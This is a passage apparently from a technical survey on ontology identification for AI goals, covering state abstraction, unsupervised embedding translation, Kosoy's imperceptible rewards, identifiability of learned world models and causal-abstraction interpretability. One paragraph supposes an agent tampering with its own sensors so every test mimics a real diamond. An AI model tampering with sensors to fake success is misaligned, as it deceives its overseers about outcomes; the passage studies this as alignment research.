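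Taylor and colleagues tried the algorithm on a cross with four arms of six cells each, a reward in the centre, and moves that succeeded with probability 0.8. The 25 cells collapsed into about six or seven groups, close to the natural answer of one group for the centre and one for each distance from it. This grouping works for reaching the centre but is useless for a goal specific to the north arm, because it merges that arm with the other three. With no reward, the algorithm's distance between any two cells would stay at 0 and all the cells would merge.

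Sensor readings can help here as well. The distance between a ground cell and a coarse cell in the corridor test can be defined as the sum of two terms. The first is 0.1 if their readings differ and 0 if they match. The second is 0.9 times the distance between the cells that the agent reaches next, under whichever action makes that distance larger. The ground right end is then 0.38 from the coarse right end and at least 0.56 from every other coarse cell. The middle ground cell is 0.47 from each of the two coarse cells between the ends. Mapping each ground cell to its nearest coarse cell gives de Blanc's best map, including the tie in the middle, and this computation has no local optima.

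Shared sensors and actions can thus make an approximate search feasible for a model small enough to write out in full, though the search may still take a lot of computation. When actions have random outcomes, each comparison of two distributions requires solving an optimisation problem, which *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) describes as computationally demanding. With 1,000 states and four actions that may be matched freely, one round of updates involves about 8 million such problems.

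Large models usually store states as combinations of variables, with compact rules for how each variable changes. Fifty lamps that can each be on or off have about a quadrillion joint states, too many to list. For models in this form, even checking a proposed grouping of states is hard. *The complexity of model aggregation* (2000) proves that the check is complete for coNP^PP, a class at least as hard as NP and probably much harder. A single pair of grouped states that behave differently refutes a grouping, but finding that pair may mean searching through all the possible ones. Even for a known pair, computing the chance of moving to a given group may mean adding up probabilities over an enormous number of next states. The result holds for both exact and approximate groupings, so tolerating error doesn't avoid the problem.

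A designer who has found one map may also want to know which other maps pass because of symmetry. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding all the symmetries of a decision process is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which is an easier problem than the colouring puzzle. Shleyfman and Jonsson, in *Computational Complexity of Computing Symmetries in Finite-Domain Planning*, proved a similar equivalence for planning problems to explain why programs find symmetries surprisingly easily in practice. For a model written out in full, discovering that a map is ambiguous may therefore be easier than finding the map.

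### Translating embeddings without paired examples

Worst-case results don't settle whether structure is enough to match two real trained networks. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using text embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces to represent the meaning of a text. A network gives similar texts similar lists, but two networks may represent the same text in completely different ways. The task was to translate one network's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

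Their method, vec2vec, trains translators in both directions through a shared intermediate representation. It combines several requirements:

- a second network, trained to detect translations, should be unable to tell them from genuine embeddings;
- an embedding should survive a round trip to the other network's space and back;
- an embedding should also survive encoding into the shared representation and decoding into its own space;
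- two embeddings should be about as similar after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million short texts, then checked how often the embedding closest to a translation, out of 8,192, was the one for the same text. The table gives this accuracy for some of the pairs, first on texts like those used in training and then on medical records:

| Translation | Similar texts | Medical records |
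|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 1% |
| E5 to GTR | 82% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because GTE and Stella were built from the same base model and leaving the embeddings untranslated also gives 100% on similar texts. The other rows involve different base models, for which untranslated embeddings do no better than chance. Even the worst results on medical records are well above chance, which is about 0.01%, but an agent could not rely on a translation that is wrong 99% of the time.

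Accuracy also varied widely for CLIP, a network trained partly on images, from 0% to 72%. The method also needs a lot of data. For translation from GTE to GTR, cutting the number of GTE embeddings from a million to 50,000 reduced accuracy from 92% to 81%, and cutting it to 10,000 reduced accuracy to 1%. Removing the round-trip requirement, the similarity requirement or the check on the shared representation reduced accuracy to 0%. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it from several starting points and kept the best result.

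Average cosine similarity alone would have hidden some of these failures. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. Between Granite and GTE, an older matching method averaged 0.85 but picked the right text about 0% of the time, while vec2vec averaged 0.87 and picked it 95% of the time.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, called vec2vec compute-intensive and unstable and proposed a much simpler method. It sorts each network's embeddings into clusters and measures how similar the cluster centres are to one another. It then searches for the pairing of centres that makes the two networks' similarities agree best, keeping the best of 30 attempts. Finally, it fits a map close to a rotation from one space to the other and refines it. Dar reports that the method matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 examples instead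 of 2 million, and runs on an ordinary processor. It works only if the similarities between clusters identify the pairing, an assumption Dar calls a conjecture.

The round-trip requirement can't identify the right translation by itself. A translator that swaps left and right in both directions makes a perfect round trip. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) found that training on a model's own back-translations often failed for languages in which the model started out weak, in some cases because the model produced the same output whatever the input. Mixing in randomly paired sentences showed the model which language to produce, but too many of them made this constant output more likely. Training worked well when back-translations made up 90% to 98% of the mix.

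These experiments show that real data can be irregular enough that its structure identifies a good map without shared labels. This is consistent with the theory of symmetries, since a set of embeddings with no symmetry leaves no equally good alternative map. But the evidence comes from networks trained in similar ways on similar kinds of text. In ontology identification, one of the two models is a person's, and nobody can collect a million vectors from it. The medical records also give reason for caution about goals, because an agent may bring about situations unlike any in the data that produced the map.

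### Defining the reward by experiments

The alternative is to state the reward in terms that every model of the world already shares. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) states it in terms of the agent's actions and observations, but doesn't require the agent to see its reward at every step. For instance, someone who donates to a charity abroad cares about an effect they may never observe.

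Kosoy first shows why the reward can't simply depend on a model's hidden states. Suppose there are three states with rewards ½, 0 and 1. The agent starts in the first and has two actions, a₊ and a₋. Under one hypothesis, a₊ always leads to the state with reward 1 and a₋ to the state with reward 0. Under the other, the actions are swapped. The agent sees the same thing in every state, so it can never find out which hypothesis is true, although the best policy is different for each. If both are equally likely and γ = 0.95, the agent can expect a total reward of 10 whatever it does, while an agent that knew the truth would get 19.5.

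In this example, the reward distinguishes two states that no experiment can tell apart. Kosoy avoids this problem by assigning rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe, for every way it might act from then on. Any model's predictions determine exactly one instrumental state for each of its hidden states. A reward on instrumental states is therefore defined in every ontology that shares the agent's actions and observations, and nobody has to find a φ.

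Kosoy also requires the reward to be continuous, so that differences in predictions matter less and less the further in the future they occur. The reward must also be affine, meaning that a mixture of instrumental states gets the corresponding average of their rewards. If a state's predictions are the same as those of a fair coin toss between states A and B, no experiment can distinguish it from the coin toss, so its reward must be halfway between theirs.

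Kosoy proves in Theorem 1 that for every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1, there is an experiment that is certain to end and a rule for scoring what the agent sees during it, such that the average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Scores can range from −2 to 2, so a single run may be far off. Conversely, every such experiment with a bounded scoring rule defines a continuous affine reward.

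Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that wants paperclips inside a box. Levers outside the box control machinery that can bend scrap metal into paperclips, and a shuttered window lets the agent look in. Opening the shutter makes the machinery move wildly and ruins whatever is inside. An agent rewarded for seeing paperclips would want the shutter open. An agent with Kosoy's kind of reward can open it now and then to learn which levers work, but has to keep it closed most of the time, because the reward depends on what the agent would have found by looking.

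This gets around the search for φ by excluding some goals. If the only sensor measures the total light from two lamps that share a switch, the states (1,0) and (0,1) lead to identical predictions and must get the same reward, so a goal about the left lamp alone can't be expressed. The exclusion matters more for a diamond maximizer. Suppose the agent has tampered with its sensors so that every test it could ever run gives the result a real diamond would give. The instrumental state and the reward are then the same as with a real diamond, even if a person nearby can see that there is no diamond.

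Kosoy considers a broader kind of reward that may also depend on what the agent observed earlier. Such a reward could penalise an agent for tampering that it remembers. But Kosoy points out that one can easily construct a reward of this kind that makes any given behaviour optimal. Kosoy also discusses goals about what happens after the agent is destroyed. If the agent then receives one fixed observation forever, everything that could happen in the world corresponds to a single instrumental state with a single reward, so a bodyguard robot has no reason to care whether its sacrifice saved anyone.

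The largest gap appears when a person has already stated the goal in terms of their own model. Each coarse state in that model has an instrumental state, because the model predicts the results of experiments, so the stated goal fixes the reward for those predictions and for mixtures of them. A better model will contain states with other predictions, and the reward has to be extended to these. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy leaves this extension to future research and sees no reason to expect de Blanc's method to produce an affine reward.

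A small example shows how much remains open. Suppose the agent can run one test on a material, either scratching it or heating it, and that in the person's model diamond always passes and glass always fails. Diamond has a reward of 1 and glass 0. If a material passes the scratch test with probability p and the heat test with probability q, every affine extension has the form

R = αp + (1 − α)q

for some number α. A new material that passes the scratch test and fails the heat test gets a reward of α, which could be anything. This is the same freedom as in the factory with rubes and bleggs.

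Kosoy suggests choosing the extension that changes as slowly as possible between instrumental states, but warns that this usually leaves several candidates. Here, with the distance Kosoy uses, it rules out α = −1 and α = 2, but every α from 0 to 1 does equally well. Another suggestion is to prefer the extension with the shortest description as a computer program. That would favour using one test over a weighted mixture of both, but it gives little reason to choose scratching over heating.

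A designer could avoid the extension by stating the goal as an experiment from the start. By Theorem 1, every goal that instrumental rewards can express can be stated this way. The designer would then have to write a test, in terms of the agent's actions and observations, that distinguishes real diamonds from everything else the agent could make. This would replace the task of locating diamonds in the agent's model.

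## What can be recovered when the ground model is itself learned?

Several lines of research learn to group states from an agent's observations, without being given the ground transition probabilities. The definitions of state abstraction start from those probabilities, and nobody has them for a real environment, which is one reason for saying that the theory assumes the hard part away. These results show that the objection is too broad, but each replaces the known model with other assumptions, and none attaches human names to the groups.

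### Learning hidden states from photographs

Suppose a machine has three buttons and a chamber that starts out empty. Button A fills the chamber with diamond with probability 0.8 and glass with probability 0.2. Button B does the reverse, and button C leaves the chamber empty. The agent sees only photographs of the chamber, and no two are alike because the lighting varies. If we treat each photograph as a ground state, there are far too many to list, but only three hidden states produce them.

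Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) named such an environment a block Markov decision process in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. Its defining assumption is that each observation could have come from only one hidden state. The photographs therefore fall into separate blocks, and there is a perfect decoder that maps each photograph to its hidden state. This decoder is a map φ that meets the transition condition, because the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the action.

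Du and colleagues learn the decoder without knowing the hidden states or their probabilities:

1. Press buttons at random, and record each photograph with the button that preceded it.
2. Train a function to predict the button from the photograph, minimising the squared error.
3. Group photographs that get similar predictions.
4. Estimate how the groups lead to one another, plan a way to reach each group, and repeat for the next time step, now predicting both the previous group and the button.

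The best prediction in step 2 is the probability of each button given the photograph:

| Hidden state | Button A | Button B | Button C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Glass | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once we know the hidden state, the rest of the photograph carries no information about the button. All photographs of diamond therefore get the same row, and the photographs form three clusters, although nobody told the agent what any of them showed.

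Du and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method decodes almost all observations correctly. The amount of data it needs does not depend directly on how many observations are possible. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the number of trials grows roughly as M²K²H log|G|, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step, K the number of actions, H the number of steps and |G| the number of candidate functions. Because the number of trials grows only logarithmically with |G|, a designer can search a very large class of functions with only a modest increase in trials.

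The experiments used simulated combination locks with three hidden states per level and four actions. In the deterministic version, only 2ᴴ of the 4ᴴ action sequences for a lock with H levels can earn a reward, which is about one in a million when H is 20. The method received noisy observations, but it still outperformed a standard learner that explored at random and saw the hidden states directly. The margin grew exponentially with the number of levels.

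### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires that different hidden states arise in measurably different ways. If buttons A and B each produced diamond and glass with equal probability, both materials would have the row (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the method would group them even if diamond burned in a later step and glass did not. In that case, the group would fail the transition condition.

The assumption that matters most for ontology identification is that the class of functions contains a correct one. Suppose a photograph has two pixels, each black or white equally often, and the chamber contains diamond if they match and glass if they differ. A correct decoder has to compare the pixels. If the class contains only weighted sums of the two, the best fit gives both pixels a weight of zero. The method then makes the same prediction for every photograph and finds one state instead of two,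 however much data it has.

*Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022) points out that earlier methods rely on a known class of functions containing the true decoder, and it examines how fast one can learn the decoder from data generated by a fixed policy. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that have a class of policies but no such class of decoders. Using a large neural network makes it more plausible that the class contains the true decoder, because the network can represent many functions. But the theorem also needs a procedure that finds the best function in the class, and training a network doesn't guarantee that.

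*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a good decoder reduces the problem to an ordinary decision process with a small table of states. The theorem about optimal coarse plans then applies, up to the errors in the decoder and the table.

### Learning a Markov abstraction

Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also assume a block decision process, but their method allows continuous coarse states. They want a map that is Markov, meaning that once the agent knows its current coarse state, its earlier coarse states and actions give no further information about which ground state it is in. They prove that two conditions together are enough:

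- inverse model: the coarse states before and after a step reveal as much about the action as the full observations do;
- density ratio: given the current coarse state, the next coarse state becomes more or less likely than usual by the same factor as every observation that maps to it.

Both must hold for every policy that treats grouped states alike.

The inverse model condition is not enough by itself. Allen and colleagues give an example with four ground states, two of which share a coarse state even though the same action leads from them to different places. The action the agent took can still be inferred from every step. But the chance that this action leads back to the starting state is 0.5 if the agent knows only its current coarse state, and 1 if it also remembers having just come from there.

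They train the map with two classifiers whose only inputs are coarse states. One predicts the action taken between two consecutive states, and the other distinguishes genuine consecutive pairs from shuffled ones. Neither uses rewards or predicts images. In a 6 × 6 grid that the agent saw as noisy images, the learned map recovered the layout of the grid, and an agent using it learned to navigate as well as one given its true coordinates. Maps trained to reconstruct or predict images had no obvious interpretation. The action classifier alone did about as well as both classifiers together, so this test didn't show a need for the second condition.

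The theorem applies to a map that meets the conditions exactly, but a trained map meets them only approximately, and only on the situations in the data. A designer can still use the conditions to train φ without a reward or a table of probabilities.

### Which block is diamond?

Du and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of a one-to-one matching between the groups the method finds and the true hidden states. The matching exists, but the method doesn't output it. In the example of the chamber, the decoder sorts photographs into groups 1, 2 and 3, and there are six ways to assign the names "diamond", "glass" and "empty" to them:

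| Group | After button A | After button B | After button C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Suppose the person knows that button C leaves the chamber empty and that one of the other two buttons mostly makes diamond and the other mostly makes glass, but not which is which. Group 1 must then be "empty", which eliminates four of the six assignments. The other two fit equally well, because swapping diamond with glass and also swapping the two buttons leaves the person's model unchanged. Although the partition is correct, an agent that guesses which remaining group is diamond has an even chance of making glass.

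Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need names for the groups of states because the agent can visit each group and observe its reward. For the same reason, *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* treats two abstractions as equivalent if they divide the ground states into the same groups. In ontology identification, the names have to come from the person's model or from labels.

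Even so, recovering the partition removes most of the uncertainty in this example. Any division of the photographs was a candidate before learning, but only two candidates remain afterwards, and one labelled photograph of diamond or glass would be enough to choose between them.

### What the data can fix

Most learned world models represent a state as a list of numbers instead of a group label. The list can contain all the right information but mix it so that no single number corresponds to anything a person would name. A property of the hidden variables is identifiable if it is the same in every model that meets the training criterion equally well.

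In an influential negative result, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that separate observations alone cannot identify the individual variables. For two or more independent hidden variables, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing the distribution of the observations. For example, let z₁ be an object's size and z₂ its brightness, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

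u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Like size and brightness, u and v are independent and normal with the same mean and variance. A model that generates images from u and v can produce the same images with the same probabilities as one that uses size and brightness, but changing u alone changes both size and brightness.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. Random starting values and training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no apparent way to tell without labels which models had separated the variables well. Their theorem does not rule out separating the variables when the data or the models have further structure, and later work has found several kinds of structure that are sufficient.

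Successive observations are one source of information about the hidden variables. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) analyse a method that gives successive observations similar representations while keeping the representation normally distributed. They assume that the hidden variables are independent and normal, and that each has the same correlation ρ with its value one step later. If ρ = 0.9, a linear function of the variables has a correlation of 0.9 between steps, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive representations less similar, so the best representation must be a rotation of the true variables, possibly with a reflection.

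The variables u and v above are such a rotation, so the ambiguity between them and z₁ and z₂ remains. Further structure can remove it:

- Different speeds. If size has a correlation of 0.9 between steps and brightness 0.5, then u now and v one step later have a covariance of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. The true variables have none.
- Several environments. If size has a variance of 4 in a second environment and brightness still has a variance of 1, the covariance of u and v there is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent.
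- Interventions. If somebody changes only the brightness, both u and v change, but only one of the true variables does.

In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) use another kind of structure, the set of observed quantities that each variable affects. Suppose z₁ affects pixels 1 and 2, and z₂ affects pixels 2 and 3, giving four links between variables and pixels. After the rotation, u and v each affect all three pixels, giving six links. Zheng and colleagues prove that choosing the rotation with the fewest links recovers every variable up to its name and sign, provided that no two variables affect exactly the same observed quantities and that effects do not cancel by coincidence. Two lamps that light exactly the same pixels would violate the first condition.

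This is a large reduction for a goal about one variable. If the variables are known only up to a rotation, such a goal has infinitely many possible readings. Three hidden variables have 3! × 2³ = 48 combinations of names and signs, but a goal to increase one of them has only six possible readings, because the designer has to choose one of three variables and one of two directions.

An agent can still plan correctly for some goals when its learned variables are an unknown rotation of the true ones. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the learned variables gives the same plans and objective values as planning with the true ones if rotating the state never changes the objective. Distance to a goal state also works as an objective if the agent encodes an image of the goal with the same encoder. "Make the object brighter" does not work, because it depends on one direction in the space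 of variables.

### When the assumptions fail

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within a broad class of environments, only normally distributed variables guarantee recovery up to a rotation. They tested how much this matters on a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, a linear map between the learned and true variables explained 95% of the variance. When the images came from recordings of a trained agent's movements, the overall figure never exceeded 50%. Those recordings violated several assumptions at once, including the normal distribution and equal speeds.

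An agent that pursues goals competently tends to generate data of this less favourable kind, and its habits can also hide what its actions do. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can recover both the hidden state and the effects of actions, up to a rotation or reflection, if observations reveal the full state, the dynamics are linear with normal noise, every hidden direction is predictable enough, and the agent's actions vary even when the state does not.

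A thermostat illustrates why actions must vary. Let z be the room's deviation from its usual temperature and a the heater setting relative to normal, and suppose that the next deviation is 0.8z + 0.6a plus noise. If the controller always sets a = −0.5z, the next deviation is 0.5z plus noise, and a model in which the heater has no effect fits the data as well as the true model does. Adding small random changes of size σ to the setting makes the true model identifiable in principle. But Zhang and colleagues show that a model's error can still be 1/σ² times larger on more varied actions than on the usual ones, which is a factor of 100 when σ = 0.1.

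The transition condition covers every action, including those the agent has hardly ever taken. The learned model may be wrong about those actions, so a designer who tests φ by comparing the learned model with the person's model on them may reject the right map.

Other results concern recovering only what a task needs. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) divides the learned variables into a task-related part and the rest. Under its assumptions, training recovers the task-related part up to an affine map, which can mix, stretch and shift the variables but not bend them. It recovers the full set of variables only up to some smooth invertible function. The theorem also requires an alignment objective to succeed during training, so identifying the task-related part depends on more than prediction.

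### What the training objective keeps

Identifiability is about information that a model retains but may scramble. Training can also remove information altogether, and what it removes depends on what the model has to predict.

A model that has to reconstruct its observations must keep whatever noticeably affects them, including the pattern on the wallpaper as well as the diamond. It may still omit something small. In a 64 × 64 pixel image, a stone that covers four pixels takes up about 0.1% of the image, so drawing it wrongly adds little to the reconstruction error.

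A model trained only to predict its own next latent variables could represent every observation as 0 and always be right. Training therefore needs something to prevent this, such as a requirement that the latent variables follow a normal distribution. Even then, a representation with too few dimensions loses information. In an experiment by Klindt and colleagues with eight true variables, a smaller representation recovered as many variables as it had dimensions and the rest poorly. They leave open which variables a model keeps.

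A model trained to predict only rewards and values can lose the most information. Suppose the training reward is 1 at every step when the chamber is full, whatever it contains, and that a full chamber stays full. A model with two latent states, "full" and "empty", predicts every reward and value exactly. It also meets the transition and reward conditions for the training reward.

Now a person wants diamond. Let h be the function that turns photographs into latent states. For a photograph x₁ of diamond and a photograph x₂ of glass, h(x₁) = h(x₂) = "full", so for any map φ,

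φ(h(x₁)) = φ(h(x₂))

So no choice of φ can distinguish diamond from glass, however many labels the designer has. In this model, buttons A and B both lead to "full" with certainty, so the agent has no reason to prefer A. If it chooses B, it gets diamond 20% of the time instead of 80%. The photographs still contain the difference between diamond and glass, so the designer could train a new model on them, but no translation of the old model's states can recover that difference.

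A designer could instead choose in advance what the model must predict. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* builds states from predictions of "outcomes", features of the environment that matter for rewards but do not depend on the task. If one of the outcomes is whether the material burns, the model must distinguish diamond from glass whatever the current reward is. The method works to the extent that the designer can list the right outcomes and the agent can detect them. Listing them brings part of the person's ontology into training from the start.

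### Do current world models keep the dynamics?

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) compared three models with different training objectives on simple simulated control tasks. They call a model faithful if distinct true states have distinct latent states and if predicting the next latent state gives the same result as encoding what actually happens next. The second requirement resembles the transition condition. To measure how well each model met this requirement, they ran the model forward from a starting observation and calculated how much of the variation in the later encodings its predictions explained.

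The table gives the result ten steps ahead for CartPole, where the agent swings up and balances a pole on a moving cart. A score of 100% would be perfect:

| Model | Main training signals | Given the true state | Given images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Observations and rewards | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | Rewards and values | 97.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | Its own latent variables | 100.0% | 96.7% |

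Models that predicted well did not necessarily earn high rewards. LeWM predicted best from images but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state, because swinging up the pole requires planning much further ahead than ten steps. TD-MPC2 could solve tasks from images despite predicting poorly. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and values and choose actions, and planned with its latent dynamics alone, its reward fell sharply on CartPole and on a similar pendulum task. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and prediction quality were essentially uncorrelated across tasks.

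Missing velocity information was part of the problem. A separate network could usually predict positions from the latent states with 0 to 7% of the error it would get with shuffled data, but for velocities the range was 3 to 22%. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities along with the images raised its ten-step score from 29.6% to 80.8% and changed its reward little.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three models on deliberately easy tasks, and they present the results as counterexamples, not as a verdict on all world models. The results are still a problem for using state abstraction on a trained agent. If the agent's latent dynamics are wrong, a correct map can fail the transition condition. And if the agent succeeds because of parts outside its latent dynamics, a map that fits those dynamics may miss what guides its behaviour.

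### Models that propose their own objects

Some recent agents write their world model as a computer program. WorldCoder wrote programs that predicted transitions and rewards, but people supplied the objects and properties the programs referred to. A later system, OPINE-World (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), has to invent its own vocabulary of objects while playing ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the agent sees only pixels and rewards and isn't told the rules or the goal.

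OPINE-World uses a language model to maintain three descriptions of a game. Notes in plain English list possible objects, rules and goals, including guesses that are too vague to program. A Python program extracts objects from the pixels, predicts what each action will do and searches for a winning plan. A table of beliefs holds counts of the observed effects of each action on each type of object in each context. When a prediction fails, the system revises the program and may change the objects as well as the rules.

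The table of beliefs helps the system notice when its ontology is too coarse. The games are deterministic, so if the same action on the same type of object has different effects, the description must be leaving out something relevant. This is the same failure that the transition condition detects. Suppose that clicking a blue tile turned it red six times and did nothing four times. The system gives each group of observations an exploration priority of

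1 − (count of the most common effect) / (1 + number of observations)

which here is 1 − 6/11, or about 0.45. If the tile turned red only when it was next to a green one, splitting the group by that property gives priorities of 1 − 6/7 ≈ 0.14 and 1 − 4/5 = 0.20. The split explains the mixed results, and the system can turn to other uncertainties.

With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4% on a measure that compares its number of actions with a human's. The language model alone scored 1.5%. With GPT-5.5, OPINE-World completed 21 games and scored 84.3%, compared with 0.5% for the language model alone. Without the table of beliefs, the Claude version completed 12 games and scored 58.2%. In nine games where removing the table affected the levels completed, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects, and the system without the table discovered 449.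 Both could model nearly everything they had observed, so the main weakness of the system without the table was that it observed less.

A program like this is much easier to translate than a list of unlabelled numbers, because a designer can read the code that extracts objects and see what it counts as a gem or a door. But the vocabulary contains only the distinctions that the system's experience has required. If real and fake gems had the same effects in every test so far, there would be no mixed results and so no reason to split them into two types. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that a program consistent with everything observed so far may be wrong about objects the agent has never encountered. They also acknowledge that extending the method to random or continuous environments would take much more work.

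## Does a map that fits a trained network show what the network represents?

A designer can read a program like OPINE-World's, but most trained networks offer only activations, the numbers their units take on while processing an input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, often guess at a simple algorithm with named variables. They then look for a map from activations to those variables such that changing a variable has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Finding such a map doesn't by itself show that the network represents what the variables describe, because a flexible enough map can make almost any network fit almost any algorithm.

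### State abstraction for networks

The theory behind this method is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The network is the ground model and the algorithm is the coarse model. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every allowed intervention i on the network has a matching intervention i′ on the algorithm such that

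φ(Run(network, i)) = Run(algorithm, i′)

The transition condition has the same form, since it requires moving and then mapping to give the same result as mapping and then moving. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) traces this kind of condition to lumpability, which is the transition condition for a process without actions.

The equation doesn't specify where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own non-overlapping block of units and computes the variable from that block alone.

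### One swap, step by step

A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches, sets B₂ to 1 if the second pair matches, and outputs "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

The following small network is adapted from an example by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and it has four hidden units:

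h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The later layers output "yes" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. The proposed map sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, and B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄. To test it, a researcher performs an interchange intervention, which copies part of the activations from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1). The hidden units are (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is "no".
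2. Run it on a source input, (1, 0, 1, 1). The hidden units are (1, 0, 0, 0) and the output is again "no".
3. Run the base input again, but replace h₃ and h₄ with their values from the source run. The hidden units are now (0, 0, 0, 0) and the output is "yes".
4. Do the same in the algorithm. B₁ is 1 in the base run and B₂ is 1 in the source run, so the output is "yes".

After the swap, the network and the algorithm both output "yes". Both ordinary runs gave "no", so this answer can't have carried over from either. A map that computed B₂ from h₃ alone would fail, because the swap would replace a 0 with a 0 and leave the network's output at "no", while the algorithm would still output "yes".

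Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

### Learning the map

Trained networks often mix variables across units, as u and v mixed an object's size and brightness, so swapping individual units doesn't isolate one variable. Instead, one can apply a rotation that undoes the mixing, swap a single variable, and then rotate back.

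Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. The researcher fixes the network's weights and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. An alignment map, initially random, converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The procedure swaps the chosen coordinates between two runs, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the alignment map so that the network's output matches the algorithm's on as many swaps as possible. In state abstraction terms, φ is the alignment map followed by a rule for reading each variable off its coordinates.

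Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, in a network trained on the hierarchical equality task, researchers could not find B₁ and B₂ in separate sets of units but did find them after a rotation. However, the definition allows any invertible alignment map, not just rotations. The map has to be invertible so that the swapped coordinates can go back into the network.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no other limit on the alignment map, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps of values that arise in actual runs, including runs that already contain earlier swaps. It has five assumptions:

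- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can;
- distinct inputs have distinct activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right answer on every input when nobody intervenes.

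Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. They prove, for example, that if weights and activations are exact real numbers, a randomly initialised transformer (the type of network behind most language models) keeps distinct inputs distinct with probability 1.

The proof builds the alignment map like a lookup table. It numbers the inputs, then translates the activations for input 7 into the coordinates (7, 7) and those for input 12 into (12, 12). Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so either one is enough to compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. Swapping the first coordinate from run 12 into run 7 gives (12, 7), which no ordinary run produces. The alignment map can therefore translate (12, 7) back into any activations not yet in use. The algorithm specifies what the output should be when the variable comes from input 12 and everything else comes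 from input 7. If that output is "yes", the proof assigns (12, 7) to unused activations from which the network outputs "yes". Some are always available, because the possible swaps can be listed one by one, while infinitely many real-valued activations lead to each output, too many to list.

In this construction, the alignment map carries out the algorithm. The network only has to preserve the information in its input and be able to produce every output. The map that replays a log of coin tosses to simulate a lamp works similarly and has the same freedom Newman objected to. Anchors at both ends don't remove this freedom, since the theorem already requires the network and the algorithm to share their inputs and outputs.

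### How well flexible maps fit in practice

The theorem doesn't imply that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. They used invertible neural networks as the flexible maps and compared them with linear maps limited to rotations and reflections.

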